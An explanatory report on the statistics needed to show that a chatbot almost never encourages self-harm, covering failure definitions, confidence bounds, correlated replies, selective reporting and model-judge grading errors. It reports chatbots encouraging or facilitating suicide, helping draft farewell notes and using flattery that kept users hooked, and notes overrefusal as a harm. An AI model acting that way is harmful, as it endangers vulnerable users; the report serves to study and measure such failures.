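# What evidence could show that a chatbot almost never encourages self-harm

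## What does the claim say, and how rare is "almost never"?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which generate each reply piece by piece and partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. People use them for homework and recipes, but also to talk about despair, and some say that they want to die. A company, a regulator or a court may want to know how often the chatbot responds by encouraging self-harm, and the reassuring answer is that it almost never does.

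Some organizations have already given versions of that answer. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported that most AI companies had tightened their safeguards in the past year, so that their chatbots "no longer encourage suicide". Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. In August 2026, it reported "almost no instances" in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

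Plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT has encouraged self-harm in particular conversations. On June 11, 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to take her own life (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A court has to establish what happened in one conversation, which an average over millions of others cannot settle. The average may still matter to whether the company took reasonable care, and it matters a great deal to a regulator.

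Nobody can test "almost never" until someone specifies the event that counts as a failure, the unit (a reply, a conversation or a user), the population, the period, and the rate with its level of confidence.

### Which replies count

The word "harmful" can cover four different kinds of reply. A chatbot can encourage self-harm by agreeing that the person should die or urging them on. It can give information about how to do it. It can help the person prepare, for instance by polishing a farewell note. It can also answer kindly but fail to mention a crisis line or another person they could turn to.

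Current models do much better on some of these than on others. The newer models that Transluce tested hardly ever endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death, and a few helped with farewell notes. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports of the same evaluation that a model may both tell a user to seek support and provide the material the user wanted in a single reply. A definition of failure therefore has to specify how to grade replies that do both.

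Chatbots leave out needed help far more often than they do anything a layperson would call encouragement. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations, using user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step toward help that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. The median model scored 94.5 percent on the criteria for avoiding harmful content. Neither figure is a rate of encouragement, because the first is about missing help and the second is a weighted share of criteria that clinicians chose for each scenario.

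Other studies merge the categories. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turned to chatbots for emotional support, has a single harmful category in its codebook that covers encouragement, instructions that facilitate harm, ignored disclosures of risk and false claims of clinical credentials. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts replies that do not fully comply with the company's own description of desired behavior. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading rated a new version of GPT-5 as 91 percent compliant, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent could be anything from a weak referral to outright encouragement.

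Anthropic asks for more separation than this in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers who apply for its grants. It wants them to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, score different dimensions separately and report results by severity. It also asks them to measure overrefusal, because a chatbot that shut down at every mention of suicide would pass a test that only counted encouragement of self-harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), points out that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself do harm.

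A failure here is a reply that encourages suicide or self-harm, under a written definition that the testers fix before the test. Self-harm includes self-injury without any wish to die, which clinicians treat as a distinct behavior. A low failure rate doesn't show how often the chatbot gives information about methods, drafts suicide notes or fails to mention a crisis line. Each of those needs its own definition and rate.

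### Unit, population and period

A failure rate can be much higher per conversation or per person than per reply. Suppose each reply to a message about suicide has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a failure, independently of the other replies. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* times *p* when that product is small. A conversation with 20 such replies then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including a failure. Someone who has 50 such conversations in a year has about a 1 in 100 chance of encountering one.

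Long exchanges do happen: NPR saw a log of nearly 1,800 pages between ChatGPT and a woman who died by suicide in 2025.

The choice of unit, conversations or replies, can also obscure what a study found. Rein and colleagues released 20 long conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately tried to make one model misbehave. Eighteen (90 percent) contained at least one violation, mostly of kinds other than encouragement, such as flattery that kept the user hooked. If each of those 18 contained only one bad reply, about 2 percent of all replies would be violations. The true share is unknown because the labels apply to whole conversations.

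The population studied matters even more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and in 9.9 percent of those cases the chatbot went on to encourage or facilitate self-harm, a category that again combines encouragement with providing means. That rate is almost 10,000 times as high as 1 in 100,000, but both figures could be right because the researchers had looked for people who had come to harm. Bad replies are likely to be concentrated in that group, so the result cannot serve as an estimate for all users.

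The population must also be defined by product and language. Developers can reach a model directly through a programming interface, while most people use an app that adds safeguards and hidden instructions. Anthropic warns researchers not to base claims about the app on tests run through the programming interface. A test in English also provides little evidence about users who write in Korean or Swahili.

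A rate applies to one version of a chatbot over one stretch of time, and it stops applying when the company changes the model or the safeguards around it. Companies replace their models every few months. Of the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected, 81 percent were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Transluce could test models of that generation only through the programming interface, because their developers had already withdrawn them from the consumer apps.

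### What a rate and its confidence mean

A failure rate is the probability that a reply is a failure, meaning the share of replies that would be failures if messages of the same kind kept arriving indefinitely. Testers see only a limited number of replies and have to infer the rate from those. This is simplest with a random sample, where replies are picked purely by chance and every reply in the population is equally likely to be picked.

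Most published tests don't use a random sample of real conversations. Rein and colleagues gave each of 23 kinds of crisis between 20 and 41 conversations, regardless of how common it is in real life. OpenAI deliberately picks test cases that are likely to draw bad replies, and says the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. The 9 percent rate of non-compliant replies above is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how often ChatGPT goes wrong with the public.

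Even a perfect random sample can mislead by chance. Testers allow for this with an upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with their result at a stated level of confidence, usually 95 percent. This means that if many teams repeated the same test on fresh samples, at least 95 in 100 of their upper bounds would be at or above the true rate. It does not mean that this chatbot has a 95 percent chance of being safe, and the bound does not account for grading mistakes or a sample from the wrong population. Establishing a smaller upper bound requires a larger sample.

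The usual formulas also assume that replies are independent, meaning that knowing whether one reply is a failure doesn't change the chance that another is. Replies within a conversation often violate this assumption because the chatbot builds on what came before. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Their logs contain 391,562 messages from only 19 people, which provide much less information than if each message came from a different person. To account for this, they grouped the data by participant when calculating the uncertainty in their estimates of which messages go with longer conversations.

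### How common the relevant messages are

Most messages to a chatbot give it no occasion to encourage self-harm. A message is relevant here if it shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, stated or implied. In October 2025 OpenAI published two estimates of how common such signs are on ChatGPT. About 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Because the definitions differ, and the user figure leaves out people who showed only implicit signs, dividing one by the other does not give the number of relevant messages per person in crisis.

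These tiny percentages represent large numbers of people. NPR multiplied 0.15 percent by 900 million weekly users and got 1.35 million people a week. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share has held steady, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

The original estimate was uncertain. OpenAI cautions that with events this uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose 500 in every million messages are relevant, and a detector finds all 500 but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others. Those roughly 500 false alarms double the measured share from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, even though the detector was right about 99.95 percent of the harmless messages.

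### The same five failures, four ways

In this report, "almost never" means fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 replies to relevant messages. This threshold is a choice, and someone could defend a stricter or looser one. With all five parts specified, the claim might read, "Of the replies that the consumer app gave to relevant messages from adults writing in English between January and March, fewer than 1 in 100,000 encouraged self-harm or suicide under the published definition, with 95 percent confidence."

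OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages are relevant, which is about 500,000 in a billion. If each gets one reply, the limit is 5 failures. To convert that to a rate per user, we need to know how many messages a person sends. The table assumes 20 a week, purely for illustration, and that each failure reaches a different person.

| Counted against | Size of the group | 5 failures amount to |
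|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| All weekly users | 50 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Relevant messages | 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weekly users with explicit signs of planning or intent | 75,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

The last row is rough, because some failures would reach people who showed only implicit signs and so aren't among the 75,000. Still, the rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 10,000, even though the chatbot's behavior is the same in every row. A company would be tempted to quote the top row, but it is the least informative, because the company could halve that rate by attracting enough cooking questions to double its total messages. It is better to state the claim as a rate per relevant message, since cooking questions don't affect that rate.

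Even a small failure rate can also mean many failures when a chatbot is widely used. If a billion people each send 20 messages a week, they send 20 billion messages, of which about 10 million, or 0.05 percent, are relevant. A limit of 1 failure in 100,000 relevant messages then allows 100 failures a week, or about 5,200 a year. If the true share of relevant messages were 0.1 percent, the same limit would allow about 10,400 failures a year.

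## What does a test with no failures prove?

Suppose a tester picks relevant messages at random, sends each one to the chatbot once, and finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may well be higher. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 replies has about a 90 percent chance of giving 100 replies without a failure. A test with no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound gets lower as the number of replies increases.

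### The rule of three

If each reply has probability *p* of being a failure, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* replies are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this chance. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean test is exactly 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* ≈ 3.

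Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to one of their examples. A new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, has caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8 percent. The old agent caused such reactions in about 0.15 percent of patients, so this result is compatible with the new agent causing them 12 times as often.

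*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to chatbots, using existing collections of prompts, the messages that testers send to a model. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model replies once to each and none of the replies is a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. The largest of the eight collections in the paper has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to 1 in 701 if there are no failures.

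To support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 replies with no failures (the exact minimum is 299,572). At 99 percent confidence, the number rises to about 460,000, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. If all 50,000 of Transluce's simulated conversations had tested a single model and none had contained a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 1 in 17,000 conversations.

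### When a few replies fail

One failure in 300,000 replies would not disprove the claim, since even a chatbot that meets the limit will fail occasionally. It does raise the upper bound. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general method in 1934. After *k* failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a test would have only a 5 percent chance of producing *k* failures or fewer. For a single failure, this means solving

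(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

where the two terms are the chances of no failures and of exactly one. The answer is about 4.7/*n*.

| Failures found | Upper bound from *n* replies | Replies needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 776,000 |

With one failure in 300,000 replies, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 63,000, so the test does not support the claim. These bounds are one-sided, meaning the whole 5 percent risk of error is that the true rate is above the bound. Many papers report two-sided intervals, which split that risk between the two ends and raise the multiplier for a test with no failures from 3.0 to 3.7.

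A test that allows no failures can reject good chatbots. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of producing 300,000 replies without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer. With 776,000 replies and up to three failures allowed, a chatbot with a rate of 1 in 200,000 passes 46 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 passes only 5 percent of the time. The tester must choose between these designs before seeing any results.

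### What a prior changes

The bounds so far use only the test results. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. The beta distribution is a convenient prior. Beta(*a*, *b*) carries about as much information as *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier replies, and *n* replies without a failure turn it into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The upper bound is then the rate with 95 percent of the updated probability below it.

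When a test has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible and gives a bound of about 3/(*n* + 1), practically the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common choice for people who want to assume little, and it gives about 1.9/*n*. To get a bound of 1 in 100,000, a tester would therefore need about 300,000 replies without a failure under the uniform prior, but only about 192,000 under the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors are not really neutral. Before any testing, both give even odds that the rate is above 50 percent, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent or of a chatbot that millions of people already use.

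The Jeffreys prior also gives a different answer after a failure. *First time seeing a rare event* uses the example of someone who has seen 100,000 dogs, one of them with two tails. With this prior, the 95 percent interval for the rate of two-tailed dogs runs from about 1 in 930,000 to 1 in 21,000. The upper end is 4.7/*n*, which matches the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound only by coincidence, because this interval is two-sided. The one-sided Jeffreys bound after one failure is about 3.9/*n*.

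Winkler and colleagues recommend putting existing knowledge into the prior. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15 percent, which was the old agent's risk, and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound was 0.11 percent instead of 1.8 percent.

For a chatbot, such knowledge would naturally come from the previous version's record. A company might argue for a Beta(1, 200,000) prior, which gives a bound of about 3/(*n* + 200,000), so 100,000 clean replies would be enough for a bound of about 1 in 100,000. But this prior lowers the bound as much as 200,000 clean replies from the new model would, and nobody has collected those replies. New models can also be worse than old ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users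 who discussed suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the app's hidden instructions had largely dealt with them. A company that uses a prior should publish it, along with the bound the test supports without it.

Treating an upper bound as an estimate can also be a mistake. James Smith, one of the three statisticians, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening program, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If the false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, she had a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. With the statisticians' best estimate of 1 in 14,000, her chance was 5.3 percent, so the cautious bound made the risk to her look smaller. If a chatbot has given 300,000 replies without a failure, the bound is 100 failures in 10 million relevant messages, but the expected number with a uniform prior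 is only about 33.

### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

Even a small test gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound may be too high to be useful. A tester can check this beforehand by calculating how often a bad chatbot would pass. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and it equals (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate that worries the tester. The table gives the paper's figures, plus a last column calculated with the same formula.

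| True failure rate | 520 replies | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 replies, ten times the limit, would still show no failures in 81 percent of tests of 2,100 replies, compared with 100 percent for a perfect chatbot. These probabilities are close, so a test with no failures gives little reason to think the chatbot is perfect.

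The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the chance of the test result if the chatbot has the worse of two failure rates, divided by the chance if it has the better one. Multiplying the earlier odds of the worse rate by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur compares a failure rate with half that rate, because developers often claim to have halved a problem. For 520 replies with no failures, the ratio between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would now give the worse rate a 44 percent chance. The same test is strong evidence when the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, cutting the chance of the worse rate from 50 to about 7 percent. When they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the chance only falls to 49.9 percent.

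For this reason Kaur objects to critics who dismiss safety tests altogether. With 520 replies and failure rates above about 1 in 750, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure. At higher rates, even a single failure can be reassuring, because someone who expected about five failures in 520 replies and saw one should lean towards a lower failure rate. Below 1 in 750, a single failure is the stronger evidence. A reproducible failure also proves that the chatbot can fail in that way, a possibility that no number of clean replies can rule out.

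Kaur turns these calculations into a "claims ladder", which gives the number of clean replies needed for claims of increasing strength. For a rate of 1 in 100, a tester needs 138 clean replies to halve the odds that the chatbot is the worse of the two candidates, 458 to cut them tenfold, and 915 to cut them a hundredfold. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the corresponding numbers are 138,629, 460,514 and 921,028. How strong the claim needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to fall a hundredfold. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that would take about 921,000 clean replies, three times as many as the upper bound alone requires.

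A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is harder to rule out when the alternative is half that rate than when the alternative is a chatbot that practically never fails. After 300,000 replies with no failures, the likelihood ratio is 0.22 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, and a lower ratio is stronger evidence against the 1 in 100,000 rate. Neither alternative is the right one in general, so a likelihood ratio means little unless the tester states both rates.

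Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, and so concludes that this kind of test can't establish a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. (The paper extends the argument to red-teaming, where each search counts as one trial.) The limit looks too low for short text replies. A developer that answers billions of messages a week can easily generate 300,000 replies, though it would find it much harder to obtain 300,000 relevant messages that are independent of one another.

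### Many replies to one prompt

The easiest way to get 300,000 replies is to write a few thousand prompts and send each one many times. The replies will differ, but they won't be independent. A prompt that leads to one failure is likely to lead to others, and most prompts will never lead to any.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if replies are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 replies per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 replies give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

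Suppose a company collects 300,000 clean replies by sending 3,000 prompts 100 times each. If the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and the effective sample size is about 27,500. The bound then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,200. Kaur notes that using the effective sample size in the formula is only an approximation, and recommends statistical models in which the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt. Under both methods, correlation makes a clean test more likely at any given failure rate, so it is weaker evidence.

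A test with no failures also gives the tester no way to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The tester has to take a value from elsewhere, such as tests of an earlier model that did fail, or just count prompts. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produced a failure, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, whatever the correlation. This bound is right in the worst case, where a prompt either always causes a failure or never does, and sending each prompt more often does not lower it. Prompts can also be related to each other. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, the safe number to count is 100.

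When Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, it reported that the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates a two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had collected five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful replies could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of the total. Anthropic added that one of the four prompts had disrupted the model in about half of its replies, far more than independent failures at such low rates would produce.

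### Stopping early and fixing what failed

The bound also holds only if the tester decides beforehand how many replies to collect and reports all of them. A chatbot that fails on average once in 100,000 replies has a 5 percent chance of giving 300,000 replies without a failure. If a company repeats the test with new messages up to ten times and publishes only a run without failures, the chance of getting such a run rises to 40 percent.

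In a subtler version, the company discards nothing. Suppose it plans to test 300,000 replies, finds one failure, and extends the test to 475,000. If it finds a second failure, it continues to 630,000, and after a third, to 776,000. At each stage it takes the correct bound from the table above, and it stops as soon as the bound reaches 1 in 100,000. With these four chances, a chatbot whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 passes about 11 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

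The company can look at the results several times if it plans for this. For example, it could divide the 5 percent risk of error equally among the four looks. Passing at the first look would then take about 438,000 clean replies instead of 300,000. Bayesian bounds do not depend on the stopping rule, provided the tester chose the prior beforehand, but they offer no protection if the tester leaves out bad runs. Kaur calls for developers to register the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. An outsider could then tell whether a clean result came from the planned test or from the tenth attempt.

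Developers usually, and rightly, try to correct the failures they find, but it is a mistake to run the same prompts again and treat the clean result as a new test. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 in 200 relevant messages, and a test with 2,100 prompts finds about ten failures. The developer trains the model on those ten cases, repeats the test and finds no failures. The formula now gives an upper bound of 1 in 701 for the failure rate. If the model learned to handle only those ten messages, it still fails on about 1 in 200 new ones.

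The formula does not apply here because the developer changed the model to suit these prompts, so they no longer work as a random sample for measuring its failures. A failure may also disappear without any correction. A prompt that leads to a failure in 1 of every 20 replies has a 95 percent chance of passing a single rerun. The old prompts are still useful for checking that known failures have not returned, but a new bound requires new prompts. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep sets of prompts under controlled access, so that developers cannot train on them.

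### What the published results support

Calculating a bound from a single-message test requires the number of distinct prompts, the number of replies to each, and the number of failures. Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Older cards seldom included all three numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 to Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and cases, and no result included the correlation needed to interpret it.

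Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a test in which the model responds to a single message about suicide or self-harm, with no earlier conversation. Anthropic wrote the messages and sorted them into clear-risk, harmless and ambiguous ones. On the clear-risk messages, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7 percent. Anthropic has since replaced both models with newer ones.

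A score of 98.6 percent means 1.4 percent of replies fell short in some way, but perhaps only some of those, or none, encouraged self-harm. If the test had 1,000 prompts with one reply each, 14 bad replies would give an upper bound of about 2.2 percent. At the same score, more prompts could bring the bound closer to 1.4 percent, but never below it. If a separate count found that none of the 1,000 replies encouraged self-harm, the upper bound for such replies would be much lower, about 1 in 330. Either bound would apply only to messages like those in the test, and to the model without the app's hidden instructions, which Anthropic leaves out of these tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the app's safety instructions improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, so the rate in the app may be lower.

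For more recent models, the companies' summaries mostly give comparisons. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than other recent Claude models. The requests covered Anthropic's whole usage policy, not only self-harm. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. Without counts, these comparisons can't be used to set an upper bound on the failure rate.

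OpenAI publishes numerical scores for self-harm, but the best-known ones come from conversations rather than single messages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score for self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933 between two versions of the model. Language models graded the replies, and OpenAI defines the score as the share without content that its policy disallows. A later OpenAI report on GPT-5.1 explains that tests of this type typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. The remaining 6.7 percent is therefore a failure rate for unusually difficult conversations, under a definition of failure broader than encouraging self-harm, and it can't be used to bound the failure rate for single messages.

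OpenAI has since added more tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, its mental health benchmark, and conversations with simulated adversarial users. Each uses a different distribution of tests, so each needs its own count of tests and failures. Pooling the counts would not give an upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary users. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

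Even a score of 100.0 percent would not show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Both companies round the self-harm scores above to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, so a chatbot that failed in almost 1 in 2,000 replies, or almost 50 times the limit, could still score 100.0 percent.

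## How do grading errors change the result?

The bounds above assume that every reply is graded correctly. In a large test, the judge is usually a language model because there are too many messages for people to read. Transluce's evaluation, for example, had more than a million. Any judge, human or model, sometimes passes a reply that encourages self-harm or flags one that doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes.

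### Missed failures and false alarms

If a judge misses some failures, a test with no flagged replies is moderately weaker evidence. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of failures and never raises a false alarm. If the chatbot's failure rate is *p*, the judge flags a share of 0.8*p* of the replies. After *n* replies without a flag, the rule of three therefore gives an upper bound on *p* of 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*, instead of 3/*n*. For 300,000 replies, that is 1 in 80,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Reaching 1 in 100,000 takes about 375,000 replies.

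False alarms distort the result much more, just as they can when counting relevant messages, because nearly every reply is acceptable. If a chatbot fails once in 100,000 replies, a test of a million replies contains about 10 failures, of which the same judge flags 8. The table shows how many acceptable replies the judge also flags.

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Failure rate if every flag counts |
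|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 8 | 100 | 7% | 1 in 9,300 |
| 99.999% | 8 | 10 | 44% | 1 in 56,000 |

With a specificity of 99.9 percent, excellent for most purposes, the raw count overstates the failure rate a hundredfold. We also can't use it to tell this chatbot from a perfect one. A chatbot that never failed would still get about 1,000 flags, and that number varies by about 30 from test to test by chance, so 8 more flags would go unnoticed.

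### Correcting the count

If testers know the judge's sensitivity *S* and specificity *C*, they can work backwards from the share of replies it flags, *f*, to the true failure rate *θ*. The flags are a mixture of caught failures and false alarms:

*f* = *Sθ* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *θ*), which gives *θ* = (*f* + *C* − 1) / (*S* + *C* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the example, 1,008 flags in a million replies make *f* 0.001008. The top of the fraction is then 0.000008 and the bottom is 0.799, which gives 1 in 100,000, the true rate.

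Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction for model judges. Testers estimate *S* and *C* from a calibration set, a collection of replies that both people and the model have graded. The corrected rate then inherits the uncertainty of those estimates as well as that of the test, and its variance is approximately

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *C*(1 − *C*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁ ] / (*S* + *C* − 1)²,

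where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of acceptable replies and failures in the calibration set. When failures are rare, *θ*² is tiny, so errors in the sensitivity hardly matter. Errors in the specificity count almost in full.

The correction is useless at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 because the top of the fraction is the difference between two small, nearly equal numbers, and a slight error in either can swamp that difference. If the judge's specificity is 99.91 percent instead of 99.9, the same 1,008 flags imply a failure rate of 1 in 7,400. If it is 99.89 percent, they imply a rate below zero. A calibration set of 10,000 acceptable replies can't separate these cases, because the expected number of false alarms is 10 but anything from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable. To get the corrected rate to within about 1 in 100,000 either way, people would have to grade roughly 60 million acceptable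 replies. Grading 300,000 test replies directly would be far less work.

Researchers have had this problem even with events much more common than 1 in 100,000. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity estimate was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, used a judge with a specificity of 96.8 percent. Whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2 percent of cases, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. That is sensible for their purpose, but a company that did the same could report a failure rate of zero when its judge was not specific enough to measure the rate.

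Youden's *J*, a common summary of a judge's quality, is the bottom of the fraction, *S* + *C* − 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises testers to report *J* because the variance grows as 1/*J*² when the judge gets worse. This is good advice, but a high *J* does not prevent grading errors from changing the result here. The judge in the example has a *J* of 0.799, higher than all the values Fiedler measured (0.09 to 0.67) for two model judges grading answers to math and biology questions.

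### Having people check the flags

The usual remedy for false alarms is to have the model grade first and people review everything it flags. In the example they would read 1,008 replies and, if they made no mistakes, confirm 8 failures. False alarms then only add to the reading, so the tester can use a judge that flags too much. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff in its own monitoring, where it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

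Reviewing the flagged replies doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. To bound their number, people also have to read a random sample of the unflagged replies. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate among unflagged replies. The test could then contain up to about 1,000 missed failures, though in the example there are 2. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 unflagged replies, or 10,000 hours of reading at two minutes each. Reading that many random replies could establish the same bound for the chatbot without a model judge. A judge does reduce the reading needed to disprove the claim, because reviewers can find 8 failures by reading about 1,000 replies instead of a million. But it doesn't reduce the reading needed to prove the claim unless the testers can learn the judge's sensitivity in some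 other way.

Testers can try to measure how often a model judge misses failures by showing it replies that people have already identified as failures. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* for judges that screen out attacks on software, applying the Clopper-Pearson bound to the share of known attacks that the judge misses. If a judge flags all of 300 known failures, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The bound is higher if the tester used the same examples to choose the judge. A tester who tries 20 versions of the judge's instructions and keeps one that caught all 300 should divide the 5 percent risk of error by 20, which doubles the bound to 2 percent.

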